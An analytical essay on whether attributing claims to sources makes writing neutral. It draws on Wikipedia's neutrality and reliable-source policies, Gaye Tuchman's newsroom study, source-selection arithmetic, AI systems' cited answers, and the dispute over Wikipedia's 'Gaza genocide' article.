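# Attributing claims to sources as a route to neutrality, on Wikipedia and in AI answers

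## How Wikipedia's neutrality rule works and how AI systems cite sources

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia, written by volunteers, that opened in 2001 and now has more than 300 language editions. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) puts its traffic at over 15 billion article views a month. The volunteers disagree about politics, religion and medicine, and no chief editor decides what an article on abortion or a war should conclude. Instead, editors follow a rule called the neutral point of view, or NPOV, which requires them to represent all the significant views in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion, and to keep their own opinions out of the article. They often do this by attributing claims to sources. If other editors would dispute the sentence "the tax cut failed", an editor can usually write that a named economist thinks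 it failed.

Many AI systems now answer questions in a similar way. A chatbot with access to web search will often report what several publications have found, with links, instead of giving its own verdict. It is hard to say whether this makes the answer neutral, because a person or a ranking program chose the publications.

### Three policies that rest on sources

English Wikipedia has three core content policies: neutral point of view, verifiability and no original research. Verifiability means that a reader can check a claim against a reliable source, one that the community accepts as accurate enough to cite. A draft article for The Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors produce, quotes the policy as it stood in the winter of 2025–26. Under that version, even an editor who is certain that something is true may not add it until a reliable source has published it. Editors must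 give an inline citation, normally a footnote, for direct quotations, anything that another editor has challenged or probably will, and contentious material about people who are alive or died recently. Any editor may remove material that needs such a citation and lacks one.

Wikipedia's policy on original research bars editors from publishing their own discoveries and conclusions. Wikipedia inherited the policy from Nupedia, the encyclopedia project that came just before it. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger writes in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that he meant the policy only to keep out theories that need peer review.

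Suppose an editor believes that a badly run dam caused a flood. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires her to cite a reliable source that blames the dam. She cannot combine a report on the rainfall with one on the sluice gates to reach that conclusion herself, because that would be original research. If she finds an engineer who blames the dam and a government inquiry that clears it, the neutral point of view policy governs whose names appear, in what order, and how much space each side gets. Throughout, she must rely on what reliable sources have published, even if her own belief is correct.

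### When an editor names the holder of a view

An editor may report an opinion but may not state it in Wikipedia's own voice, meaning as fact, without attribution. This applies even to opinions that hardly any reader would dispute. In the policy's example, an article should not state that genocide is an evil action, but it may report that a named person has called genocide the epitome of human evil.

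In a milder example, about an imaginary player, an editor cannot write "John Doe is the best baseball player." The editor can write that Al Kaline and Joe Torre have praised his skills, or can drop the praise and give the figures behind it, such as a league-leading batting average over several seasons. "Many people think" does not count as attribution because it names no one a reader could look up, and "most people think" needs at least one published survey to support it.

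When reliable sources make conflicting assertions, Wikipedia editors treat those assertions as opinions and attribute them, even when the matter is factual and at least one source must be wrong. If two governments dispute a death toll, for example, editors have to attribute each figure to its source.

Presenting an undisputed fact as someone's opinion also breaches the rule. An editor should write that the sky is blue, not that some source believes it is, because naming who believes it suggests that others disagree. Johnson and colleagues give "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" as an example of the same fault. In-text attribution (naming in the sentence who holds the view) changes what the sentence asserts, whereas a footnote lets readers check the claim without changing it.

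An early copy of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, from 2001–02, explains why editors adopted attribution. A collaborative encyclopedia faces endless "edit wars", in which one person writes *p* and the next changes it to not-*p*. If the article instead reports that A holds *p* and B holds not-*p*, both editors can accept it, because the truth of "A holds *p*" does not depend on the truth of *p*. The policy treats "God exists" as an opinion and "Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists" as a fact.

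Wikipedia defines a fact as "a piece of information about which there is no serious dispute". This depends on whether a claim is disputed, not whether it is true, so a claim that everybody accepts can count as a fact even if it is false, and many opinions are true. Two editors who agree on everything else may differ over whether doubts about a finding amount to a serious dispute, and therefore over whether to present it as a fact or as somebody's view.

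Editors should also attribute claims in a neutral tone, preferring "Jim said he paid for the sandwich" to "Jim claimed he paid for the sandwich", which casts doubt on Jim. The early policy also noted that an article can favour one side through the selection and order of its facts, for instance by rebutting each argument as soon as it appears.

### Due weight and false balance

Accurate attribution can still mislead, as a sample sentence in the current policy shows. In it, Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a program to exterminate the Jews, and David Irving disputes his analysis. Wiesenthal was a survivor who tracked down Nazi war criminals, and Irving is a British writer and Holocaust denier. The sentence reports both men's views accurately, but because it names one person on each side, a reader who didn't know the history would think the matter was an open argument between two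 activists.

Editors guard against this by applying due weight, which means giving each view space and prominence in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Besides word count, a place near the top of the article, a photograph, or setting two statements side by side can give a view weight. For example, the article on the Earth does not directly mention modern belief in a flat Earth, but the article on the flat Earth can discuss the belief at length if it makes clear that hardly anyone now holds it.

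In September 2003 Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, posted a rough test to a mailing list, and the policy still includes a paraphrase of it. If the majority holds a view, an editor should easily be able to support it with commonly accepted reference texts. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent adherents. A view that only an extremely small minority holds does not belong on Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

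The test is appealing because editors can apply it by checking published sources. Under the policy, a view's popularity among the general public or Wikipedia's own editors carries no weight. A belief that half a country shares may get very little space if the reference works and newspapers that editors trust ignore it. Somebody who can prove a theory that nobody yet believes must get it into reliable sources before it can be included in Wikipedia.

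False balance means presenting two views as comparable when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. The policy quotes a 2011 warning from the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, that setting an opposing view against a scientific consensus without regard to due weight might make viewers think an issue is more controversial than it is. Experiments can test whether audiences do react that way. Equal treatment is still right when reputable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent. Editors then describe both sides and look for a more detached work that surveys the disagreement. Johnson and colleagues stress that an editor who follows the policy neither resolves a controversy nor adopts a middle ground.

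They also think due weight is much harder to assess than biased language, which seems right. Anyone can spot "the greatest" in a sentence, but checking whether each view gets due weight requires a survey of the sources on the topic, and for most articles nobody has made one.

### Biased sources and unreliable sources

Weighing views by their proportion among reliable sources works only as well as editors judge which sources are reliable. Editors distinguish biased sources, which represent one viewpoint, from unreliable ones, which get facts wrong. An openly partisan magazine with careful fact-checkers can be a reliable source. Johnson and colleagues, four of whom work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, give the example of a government source. It may present only the official view and still be highly reliable on what the government's position is. Under the policy,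 editors weigh a biased source against others and may not exclude it merely because it contradicts their own opinion.

Wikipedia's policy on sources tests content as well as procedure. In an April 2024 copy of its verifiability policy, Wikipedia classes a source as questionable if it has a poor reputation for fact-checking, too little editorial oversight or an apparent conflict of interest, which are all tests of procedure. But its examples include publications whose views other sources widely consider extremist or promotional. That is a test of content, as judged by established outlets, and a publication could in principle fail it without ever getting a fact wrong.

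Editors of English Wikipedia often debate the same outlets, so they keep a page called Perennial sources that summarizes the current consensus on them. Johnson and colleagues insist that editors judge reliability claim by claim, with stricter standards in some fields such as biomedicine, and that the page is not a fixed list of approved and forbidden sources. That is a fair account of the rule, but the page exists to save editors from repeating old arguments, so it probably steers them towards some outlets and away from others. It helps to shape the source pool, the set of sources that a writer may draw on after exclusions. Source selection includes both deciding what enters the pool and deciding what to cite from it.

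### How the wording changed

Reliable sources were not always this central. The Wikipedia editor Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, dates English Wikipedia's first neutrality policy to February 2001. In his original statement, preserved in the early copy of the neutral point of view policy, Wales asked for writing that both supporters and opponents of an idea could agree on. He recommended that editors describe what people believe "rather than what is so". Under the longer version that followed, editors were to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and never let an article "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". They were also to give each view space in proportion to its following "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties".

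By 2007, Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy had changed which views editors had to represent fairly. The opening sentence of a copy from that year limits the requirement to significant views "published by reliable sources". The sentence that Johnson and colleagues quoted in October 2025 has the same limit and now requires editors to represent those views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias".

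Wikipedia's neutrality policy no longer bans implying that one side is correct, though some of the ban's spirit remains. The draft for The Signpost includes the line "Wikipedia aims to describe disputes, but not engage in them", and elsewhere the policy calls for a tone that neither endorses nor rejects a point of view. In practice, an editor who finds that the reliable sources agree may state their answer in Wikipedia's own voice, even if many people outside those sources reject it.

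Sanger, who dates his last draft of the policy to January 2002, regards all this as a reversal. (The community banned him from the site in June 2026 after finding that he had canvassed for support elsewhere, according to The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026).) He argues that a text can be neutral only relative to some range of views. An encyclopedia of American politics may take a right to own firearms for granted and discuss only its limits, but the same passage would look biased in an encyclopedia of British politics. Wikipedia defines its range with the phrases "significant views" and "reliable sources". People with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so he thinks a community that rules on reliability before considering neutrality has already taken a side. In Wikipedia's case, he thinks it is the side of a secular, academic and progressive Western establishment.

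Sanger would allow far more sources, even blogs and tweets by relevant authors, and have editors attribute disputed claims more aggressively. As a general rule, he would give competing views equal space. Even for the flat Earth theory, he would have editors write that astronomers commonly regard it as pseudoscience, whereas editors today could simply call it pseudoscience.

The point about range is hard to answer. Sanger concedes that no encyclopedia can represent every view, so there must be some limit, and a rule for treating the included views fairly cannot justify that limit. His account of the policy's history is weaker. The early neutral point of view policy, which contains the sentence about insinuation that he wants back, did not require equal space and let editors describe minority views in less detail than popular ones. Editors had to present pseudoscience as a minority view and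 explain how scientists had received it, and they did not have to "give equal validity" to completely repugnant opinions.

Due weight has been part of the policy almost from the beginning. The changes are in whose opinions count towards the weight and how readily an article may state the majority's conclusion as its own. The current text gives mixed guidance on the second point. It says that editors take no stand on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience "as encyclopedia writers", but further down it instructs them to describe pseudoscientific views clearly as such.

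Other language editions set their own rules, and Johnson and colleagues counted 126 with their own neutrality policy. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short common standard, chiefly for small Wikipedias that have never had the time to write one, and opened it to discussion until July 15. According to Risker, a member of the group, the English policy already contains everything in it. Under the draft, articles should be "impartial and objective", although the 2001–02 policy was deliberately worded to avoid claiming that objectivity exists. The draft covers reliable sources but not proportion, so a small Wikipedia that adopted this text alone would have no rule about how much room to give each view.

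### How an AI system makes a cited answer

A cited answer is an AI system's answer that names or links the sources it draws on. The system first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search program then looks in an index of web pages for text that shares words with the queries or is close to them in meaning. A ranking program orders the results, and only the top passages go to the language model. The model writes the answer using the question, those passages and what it learned from its training data, which commonly includes a good deal of Wikipedia. Some systems have the model add citations as it writes, while others use a separate program to match the finished sentences to pages.

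The chatbot's pool of sources is the search index, and much of the selection happens through ranking, which no editor has to defend on a public discussion page. The links resemble Wikipedia's footnotes more than its in-text attribution, because a chatbot can state a contested claim in its own voice and add a link. A link also doesn't establish citation support, which means that the cited page says what the sentence says. The model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training and attached a page that only covers the same subject.

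On Wikipedia or in a chatbot's answer, a sentence of the form "A says *p*" can be true and properly sourced even though the decision that mattered was choosing to cite A. Does attribution achieve neutrality, or does it move the judgment from the conclusion to the choice of sources, where fewer readers will think to look for it?

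## Theory: which judgments remain once a claim is attributed

Attributing a claim means replacing a sentence *p* with "S says *p*", which can be true even if *p* is false. For example, "The traders' association says the road closure hurt the shops" is true if the association says so, even if the closure didn't hurt the shops.

Newspaper reporters relied on attribution decades before Wikipedia. *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, a Spanish translation of a 1972 article by the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, gives the example of a hypothetical senator who says that the United States lags behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. A reporter can't check this before his deadline and may never be able to, but he can establish that the senator said it. Reporters treat "X said A" as a fact even when A is false.

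### The case for attribution

Wales built Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy on the same step. In his original statement of the policy, he wrote that what people believe is "a matter of objective fact", which an encyclopedia can present quite easily. An article should not argue that corporations are criminals, but it can report that some people believe so, give their reasons, and then give the other side's. Nor should it argue that laissez-faire capitalism is the best social system, a view Wales said he held himself.

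The longer version, which Sanger helped to draft, added that a description of a dispute is fair if all the major participants can agree that it presents their views sympathetically and as completely as possible. Editors can apply this standard without deciding who is right.

The early policy ended with a list of objections and replies. One objection was that neutrality is impossible because objectivity does not exist. The drafters replied that even a relativist can describe a dispute, since this doesn't require a "view from nowhere", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for a description of the world from no particular standpoint. They considered it an empirical question whether anyone can do this fairly, and they thought capable textbook writers and journalists showed every day that people can. Another objection was that writers would have to lie on behalf of people they think are wrong.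 The drafters answered that a writer would be asserting only that someone makes an argument, and that omitting it would leave out real information.

They also wanted articles not to push an opinion, so that readers would be freer to form their own. Sanger still gives this as the purpose of neutrality.

All this is a good reason to prefer "S says *p*" to a bare verdict when people disagree about *p*, but a text made of such sentences isn't necessarily neutral. The drafters knew this, and told editors who report one opinion to report the competing opinions as well. Their standard of fairness also requires editors to decide whose agreement counts. Wales wanted wording that "essentially rational people" could accept, and the later drafters wanted to satisfy the major participants, so an editor must first judge who is rational and who is major.

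### Six decisions that remain

Suppose a town closes its high street to cars for a year, and people then disagree over whether the closure hurt the shops. A writer who attributes every contested claim and quotes everyone accurately must still decide which claims count as contested, which sources to include, how much weight to give each, how to describe them, which reporting verbs to use and what to put first. Wikipedia's NPOV dispute essay, an explanatory page without the force of policy, warns editors that a loaded title can also bias an article.

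She can't attribute everything. Tuchman's newsroom informants illustrated this with an absurd society notice, in which a man and his so-called wife hold what might be described as a party at what people generally call their home. Any claims left unattributed affect how readers see the rest. If the article states in its own voice that the closure cut air pollution, but attributes to the traders the claim that it cut sales, the benefit looks like a fact and the cost like a complaint. Attributing the benefit and stating the cost in the article's own voice would reverse that impression.

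The reporters Tuchman watched settled such questions by common sense, by which they meant what most reporters took for granted. One editor told her that everybody said Senator Eugene McCarthy appealed to intellectuals, so the paper printed it as fact, though he didn't know whether it was true. Common sense could also keep out a correct claim. Tuchman retells a story about John F. Kennedy, who as a novice reporter in Britain after the Second World War correctly predicted that Winston Churchill's Conservatives would lose the election. His employers at the Hearst news service practically accused him of being crazy.

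Wikipedia's early policy let editors take some disputed claims for granted, since hardly any article could be written otherwise. An article on the evolution of horses could assume evolution and briefly point readers elsewhere for creationist objections. That is sensible, but an editor has to decide which side's view the article assumes.

The choice of sources can bias the high street article just as easily. If the writer admits tax records and university studies but no posts by shopkeepers, she can quote each source exactly and include nothing from the people who went out of business. In Tuchman's newsroom, reporters learned by trial and error whether an individual was reliable, but they expected the head of an organization to have more facts than other people. They also trusted institutions to follow their own procedures. A father about to be accused of neglect over his daughter's death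 from cystic fibrosis came to the paper to protest his innocence. Senior editors rejected the story because it left too many questions open. When the police wouldn't talk about the case, the editors inferred that a charge was coming and that there must be evidence behind it. They may have been right, but they treated the silence of the police as evidence while requiring evidence for the father's statement.

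The weight a view gets depends on whom the writer counts. Perhaps most transport economists think the closure did no harm, while most shopkeepers on the street think it did. A writer could then correctly attribute opposite conclusions to "most of those who have studied the closure" and "most of those who lived through it". Sanger makes the same point about Wikipedia's editors, who defend their articles by appealing to the majority of mainstream sources.

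Descriptions are harder to police, because two true descriptions of the same person, such as "a professor of transport economics" and "a professor who advised the council on the closure", can have opposite effects. If the writer mentions interests on only one side, readers will discount that side. It would be better to mention them all, but then the writer has to find them and decide which are relevant. Punctuation can also affect how readers see a source. Tuchman observed that quotation marks around "New Left" turned the group's name into merely what it called itself, which put its legitimacy in question.

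Attribution changes *p* to "S says *p*", but some reporting verbs still commit the writer to *p*. "Said" leaves *p* open. "Claimed" does too, but it invites doubt. A reader will take "The council admitted that sales fell" to mean that sales did fall and that the council would have preferred to hide it. "Pointed out" also presents *p* as true, so a writer who uses either of these last two verbs takes a side on the claim, even though the sentence names a speaker and looks like attribution.

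Even a milder verb can draw objections. Sanger objects to the statement, in Wikipedia's biography of the American commentator Candace Owens, that she "has claimed" that people exaggerate the effects of white supremacy. He calls this Wikipedia's own voice, although the sentence attributes the view to Owens. His better complaint is that the article omitted how Owens or her defenders would respond.

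According to Tuchman, reporters have most trouble defending what they put first, because they can't say that somebody else chose it. One reporter led his story about a march against the military draft with the number of people there and the number of draft cards they displayed. He called an afternoon paper's story biased because it led with a violent incident, when all but two or three of the thousands present had been peaceful. Tuchman supposed that the rival reporter would have defended his own opening in the same terms, as the main fact of the event. She also notes that an accusation is more newsworthy than a denial, so it tends to come near the top, where more readers will notice it. Senator Joseph McCarthy, the anti-communist campaigner of the 1950s, exploited this skilfully.

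### A hundred sources

Some arithmetic shows how much can depend on source selection alone. Suppose that 100 publications have covered the high street, of which 60 affirm that the closure hurt the shops and 40 deny it. An editor applies a reliability test that removes 10 of the affirming sources and 30 of the denying ones. This leaves 50 against 10, so the share that affirms rises from 60% to 83% and the share that denies falls from 40% to 17%. If the editor also has a rule that a view needs 20% of the sources to count as significant, the denial disappears from the article. (Wikipedia has no such number, but editors who decide that a minority is too small to mention are drawing a line somewhere.)

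The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two sides' pass rates. Five-sixths of the affirming sources passed and only a quarter of the denying ones did, so an affirming source was 10/3 times as likely to pass. There were 60 affirming sources and 40 denying ones before the test, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by 10/3 gives 5 to 1 afterward. A much stricter test that removed nine-tenths of each side would have left 6 against 4, the original proportion.

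Whether the test improved the article depends on what it measured. Suppose it checked whether each publication had reported the shops' takings correctly, and the 40 rejected publications had not. Then the original 60 to 40 split overstated the case for denial, because three-quarters of the publications on that side used wrong figures. The 83 to 17 split is a better guide to what careful sources found. Dropping the denial entirely is harder to justify, because the ten remaining sources passed the same accuracy test as the other fifty and the editor removed them for being few.

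Now suppose that the test admitted only members of a press association, that publications sympathetic to the closure seldom join it, and that the rejected sources had made no more mistakes than the accepted ones. The 83% would mostly reflect who belongs to the association. The finished article could be identical in both cases, with every quotation accurate, so a reader could not tell whether the editor had excluded unreliable sources or sources sympathetic to the closure.

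Someone with access to the rejected sources could find out by taking facts that both camps accept, such as dates, totals and the wording of public statements, and comparing how often admitted and rejected publications got them wrong. The lopsided removal proves nothing by itself, since publications on one side of a dispute may be less careful. But if the error rates are about the same, accuracy doesn't explain the rejections. She should also check whether the sources are independent. If forty of the fifty affirming publications copied one agency report, the fifty provide much less evidence than fifty independent reports would.

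The threshold also lets a small change in the number of accepted sources cause a large change in coverage. If the test had let through three more denying sources, 13 of the 63 sources, or just over 20%, would have been denying ones, and the denial would have gone from no space to about a fifth of the article.

An AI system that reads only a few pages can also leave out a minority view entirely, even without a rule about significance. If it drew five pages at random from the original 100, there would be about a 7% chance that none of them denied the harm. If it drew five from the 60 that survived the test, the chance would be about 39%. Real ranking programs don't draw at random, so a minority view may appear more or less often than these figures suggest.

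### Attribution as protection for the writer

In the cases so far, the writer might be trying to be fair. Tuchman thought attribution also served reporters' own interests. She observed reporters at a metropolitan daily with a circulation of about 250,000, where they worried about deadlines, libel suits and reprimands from their superiors. If someone attacked a story, a reporter could answer that he had quoted other people instead of giving his own opinion. Her abstract describes objectivity as a "strategic ritual protecting newspapermen from the risks of their trade". By a ritual she meant a routine procedure that has little bearing on its stated purpose.

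In her most telling case, a delegation met a federal attorney after a massacre of black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina. A reporter asked the group's minister how he felt about the attorney's conduct, and the minister answered at length about people's emotions going unheeded. The reporter pressed him on whether he was, in short, dissatisfied. The minister said that the attorney had been unnecessarily harsh, looked at a friend, and settled on the word "cruelty". The reporter later told Tuchman that he had sought out the interview to get such statements, so that he wouldn't have to editorialize by calling the attorney cruel himself.

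The minister did say it, and presumably meant it, but the reporter had decided what the story should say before he found someone to say it. The press critic Jay Rosen attacks the same habit as the View from Nowhere, his term for reporting written as if the reporter had no standpoint. According to Boing Boing's *Jay Rosen* (2011), Rosen cites the journalist Peter Goodman, who described a routine of "laundering my own views" by getting someone at a think tank to say what he wanted to tell the reader. Rosen wants journalists to offer narratives that frame the facts and put them in context.

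American newspapers used to be much more open about where they stood. According to Jack Fuller's *News Values*, most of them propagandized on nearly every page until well into the twentieth century, and people bought them knowing what they would find. That isn't obviously better for readers, but at least they knew whose judgment they were getting.

Tuchman's evidence comes from ten news stories, nine of them from her own field notes at one paper. It shows that reporters can use quotation to pass on their own opinions, but not how often they do. Even if the procedures cannot be said to achieve objectivity, as she concludes, they could still do some good, because a reporter who must find a real person to say "cruel" can't print the word if nobody will say it.

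Rosen's criticism doesn't refute Wikipedia's policy, whose drafters had explicitly disclaimed any view from nowhere. It does apply to an article that shows readers only attributed opinions and not who chose them. Wikipedia has some protection because editors with opposed views work on the same page and can ask why an article quotes one minister and not another. A reporter working alone, or a language model that composes an answer in seconds, has no opposing editor to question the selection.

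### Who decides what is reliable

Some critics in philosophy doubt that even a fair-minded crowd of editors would solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, feminist epistemology centers on the situated knower, someone whose knowledge reflects her particular perspective. Menking and Rosenberg (2021) apply this tradition to Wikipedia in *WP:NOT, WP:NPOV, and Other Stories Wikipedia Tells Us*. They argue that Wikipedia presents itself as a store of established facts but is also a social space in which editors decide what the facts are. They contend that the "five pillars", the community's summary of its basic principles, help entrench the gender gap and the lack of diversity among both editors and articles, and that editors who uphold them in good faith may end up resisting reasonable calls for inclusion.

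Due weight is one way this can happen. If publishers paid little attention to a group for a century, an editor who faithfully follows published sources will also pay it little attention, even if she cites every sentence properly. Menking and Rosenberg propose different pillars, drawing on the philosopher Lorraine Code's idea of epistemic responsibility and Helen Longino's idea of procedural objectivity. Longino looks for objectivity in how a community criticizes its own claims, so it matters a great deal who takes part.

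The Signpost's reviewer thought that the article would help editors see their assumptions about reliable sources, but that most would never read it because it was so dense. The same issue, *Feminist critique of Wikipedia's epistemology, Black Americans vastly underrepresented among editors* (Markworthen and Bayer, 2021), covers a Wikimedia Foundation survey of contributors. Among 195 respondents in the United States, 89% were white, compared with 72% of the population, and 0.5% were Black, compared with 13%. As Bayer points out, 0.5% of 195 appears to be one person, so the exact figure means little, though the gap is still large. We can learn from the survey who is making decisions about sources, but not how different people would have decided.

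Sanger would reject most of this on political grounds, since he thinks Wikipedia is already too progressive. Yet, like Menking and Rosenberg, he traces bias to what editors assume about reliable sources. That agreement supports the view that the judgment has moved into source selection. But they disagree about which voices are missing, which is a reason to be wary of treating either complaint as proof of bias in a particular direction.

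### Why neutrality can only be approximated

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI answer could be completely neutral, because the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are political positions too, and that refusing to act favours whoever is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the true intentions behind it are hidden. AI adds technical obstacles. People with biases produce and select the training data, and a model whose answers were neutral on average could still give a biased one.

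Some of these arguments count against attribution more than others. The point about moderate views is decisive against a system that averages left and right, but Wikipedia's drafters had already ruled that out. The argument that neutrality rests on values applies fully to the drafters' policy, because they wanted readers to think for themselves, and someone who believes that an encyclopedia should teach a revealed truth has no reason to accept that aim. Silence can help the stronger side even in an attributed text, if the weaker side has published little for it to cite.

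Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A model can refuse a question, avoid it with a related remark, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. Across many answers, a system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's own leaning, or document its biases. A market can also offer many systems with different leanings.

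Presenting all reasonable viewpoints, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism" after the philosopher John Rawls, is the closest of these approaches to Wikipedia's method. The paper rates it well on usefulness and fairness but poorly on safety and clarity. It may give readers too much to take in and may create false balance. The paper also acknowledges that people dispute which viewpoints count as "reasonable", and that Rawls left the term vague on purpose. A developer therefore has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, much as Wikipedia's editors have to decide which sources are reliable.

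They also tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 3,000 prompts, made by putting 150 political opinion questions in 20 formats each. GPT-4o gave a pluralist answer 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and a small check by two people found 75% agreement. A more important limitation for attribution is that the labels record only whether an answer presented several views, so a model could score perfectly while always choosing weak spokesmen for one side.

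### The regress, and how far it goes

Applying a rule for choosing sources also takes judgment. Suppose an editor admits only publications with a good reputation for accuracy. To learn their reputations, she consults other publications, and she needs a reason to trust those. She can attribute that judgment too, by writing that source S₁ is reliable according to S₂, but then someone can ask whether S₂ is reliable. She must either go on forever, return to a source she was trying to justify, or stop at something she accepts without attributing it to anyone.

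This argument succeeds against complete neutrality. Attribution can't remove every judgment from a text, because somebody has to choose the last source in the chain. But an editor who states without attribution that the closure hurt the shops faces the same regress. She also relied on some evidence and not on other evidence, and she has told readers less about which evidence she used.

Defenders of attribution can therefore reply that readers can inspect a choice of sources. A reader who sees that an article relies on the traders' association can look up what the association said, ask who funds it, and propose another source. On Wikipedia, an editor who thinks an article is slanted can put a notice at the top, which other editors should leave in place until there is consensus that they have resolved the dispute. She must then set out specific problems on the discussion page, and if the article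 gave only a verdict, without naming its sources, she could say little except that she disagreed.

This advantage is limited because readers can inspect the sources a writer cited but can't see which ones she left out unless somebody reconstructs the pool she chose from. In the high street example, an article citing fifty publications would look unusually thorough. Wikipedia's editors argue about exclusions in public, so a patient critic can find many of them, but a chatbot's user normally has no such record to search.

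Another reply is that an approximation can be better or worse even if perfection is impossible. Henriques (2021) reviews theories of journalism in *A objetividade jornalística por aproximação ou como ritual estratégico* and contrasts Tuchman's account of objectivity as a strategic ritual with an intersubjective account, in which reporters can approach objectivity by degrees. But we need a standard to call one text more neutral than another, and a critic can ask who chose it.

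People on both sides of a dispute can sometimes agree that a change makes an article fairer, such as when the writer corrects a misquotation, changes "admitted" to "said", or discloses everyone's interests instead of one side's. They probably won't agree if she gives two of the shopkeepers' paragraphs to the economists. So we can rank some versions of a text, though not all, without first deciding what perfect neutrality would be.

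The regress is also less of a problem when opponents accept some of the same evidence. People who disagree about the high street may still accept the same tax records, and can use them to find out which newspapers got the figures wrong. In the argument over how Wikipedia should word its coverage of Gaza, the parties also disagree about which institutions and publications to trust, so they have much less to base a mutually acceptable test on.

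## Records of disputes over weight and sources on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's software keeps every version of every article, and editors argue about each article on its public discussion page. Anyone can therefore look up the reasons editors gave in a dispute, who made the decision and how the text changed. Editors' motives are harder to learn, because most editors write under pseudonyms and some coordinate off the site.

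It is also hard to know how typical any one dispute is. Editors of English Wikipedia held more than 7,300 requests for comment in one seven-year period, and journalists could have covered only a few of them. When two editors settle an argument by adding "according to the inquiry" to a sentence, nobody outside Wikipedia hears about it. Attribution failed to settle most of the famous disputes, so they probably make attribution look less effective than it is.

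In a request for comment, editors debate a disputed question and a "closer" then records a decision. The Jewish Journal, a Los Angeles newspaper, explains that the closer is an uninvolved administrator or editor in good standing who judges whether there is consensus for the change. Some requests never reach a decision, either because experienced editors ignore them or because they become so long or controversial that nobody closes them.

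The people who take part in these disputes aren't representative of Wikipedia's readers, or even of its editors. More than 160,000 users have commented in discussions about deleting articles, but 1,218 of them wrote over half of the comments. To edit articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, a person needs an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits. This rule shuts out vandals and newly recruited activists, but also most of the Israelis and Palestinians who know the events firsthand.

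The Jewish Journal reviews seven requests for comment about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and argues that the consensus leaned towards the Palestinian narrative. The first concerned a sentence in the article on the Gaza war, which said that "numerous commentators" had identified the Israeli occupation as a cause of the war. Editors fought over the sentence even though it already attributed the view, if vaguely. Seven examples a critic chose can't establish a general lean, and the decisions might simply follow the reliable sources. To find out, someone would have to compare the decision in every request on the topic with the sources available at the time.

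### The "Gaza genocide" article

In 2024, editors spent about two months debating the title of an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" before renaming it "Gaza genocide" in July. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reported in *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* that supporters of the new title argued that academics broadly agreed with it, and cited articles by Holocaust historians, genocide scholars, human rights professors and legal experts. Ynetnews called the discussion biased against Israel and said it disregarded opposing views. That November, editors also added Gaza to Wikipedia's list of genocides.

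"Allegations" had been a kind of attribution, since it showed that somebody was making a charge. It also cast doubt on the charge, much as "claimed" does. Without it, the title uses the word "genocide" in Wikipedia's own voice. A title has little room to name who holds a view. In a list of genocides, editors can add a note to an entry, but they still have to decide whether to include Gaza.

By November 2025, the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's Gaza genocide article defined its subject as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in the Gaza Strip and named Israel as responsible. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* reproduces the whole paragraph, which also lists the acts involved, such as mass killings and starvation, and then the bodies and scholars who have "recognised" the genocide.

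Wales objected on November 2, 2025, in a post on the article's discussion page. He wrote that a reporter had asked him about the article in an interview, but did not say which one. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, describes his appearance on CNN the next day, when Walter Isaacson read him the opening sentence and Wales called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time. In his post, Wales complained that the article stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, although this was "highly contested". He thought this broke the rules on neutrality and attribution and needed immediate correction. A neutral article, he suggested, would begin by saying that "multiple governments, NGOs, and legal bodies have described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide. (He actually wrote "rejected the characterization", but the sense is the same.)

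Sanger joined in two days later. According to a letter published by the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR, 2025), he complained that the article took one side in an ongoing dispute and pointed out that Israel's government describes the same events as a legitimate military campaign against Hamas.

Before Wales posted, someone had already locked the article against editing because of the disputes over it. Gizmodo first reported that Wales had locked it, then corrected this. The distinction matters because he has no special editorial powers. He said he was writing in a personal capacity, but he also told editors, according to Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias*, that their consensus could not override neutrality. In Wilmot's account, one editor told him, "Show your homework and argue your position." Wikipedia's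 policy does include the rule Wales cited, but editors still decide by consensus what neutrality requires of a particular sentence.

A few editors thanked Wales, but most of the replies that reached the press opposed him. NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite 'Gaza genocide' entry* (2025), which is sympathetic to his opponents, quotes three of them. An editor called Hemiauchenia asked why the largely impartial UN and human rights scholars should be given no more weight than commentators and governments with an obvious stake in the answer. Cortador replied that Wikipedia had never treated all voices as equal, and that if it had, its article on the Earth would say the planet's shape was debated. Darouet accused Wales of asking editors to betray scholarship under political pressure.

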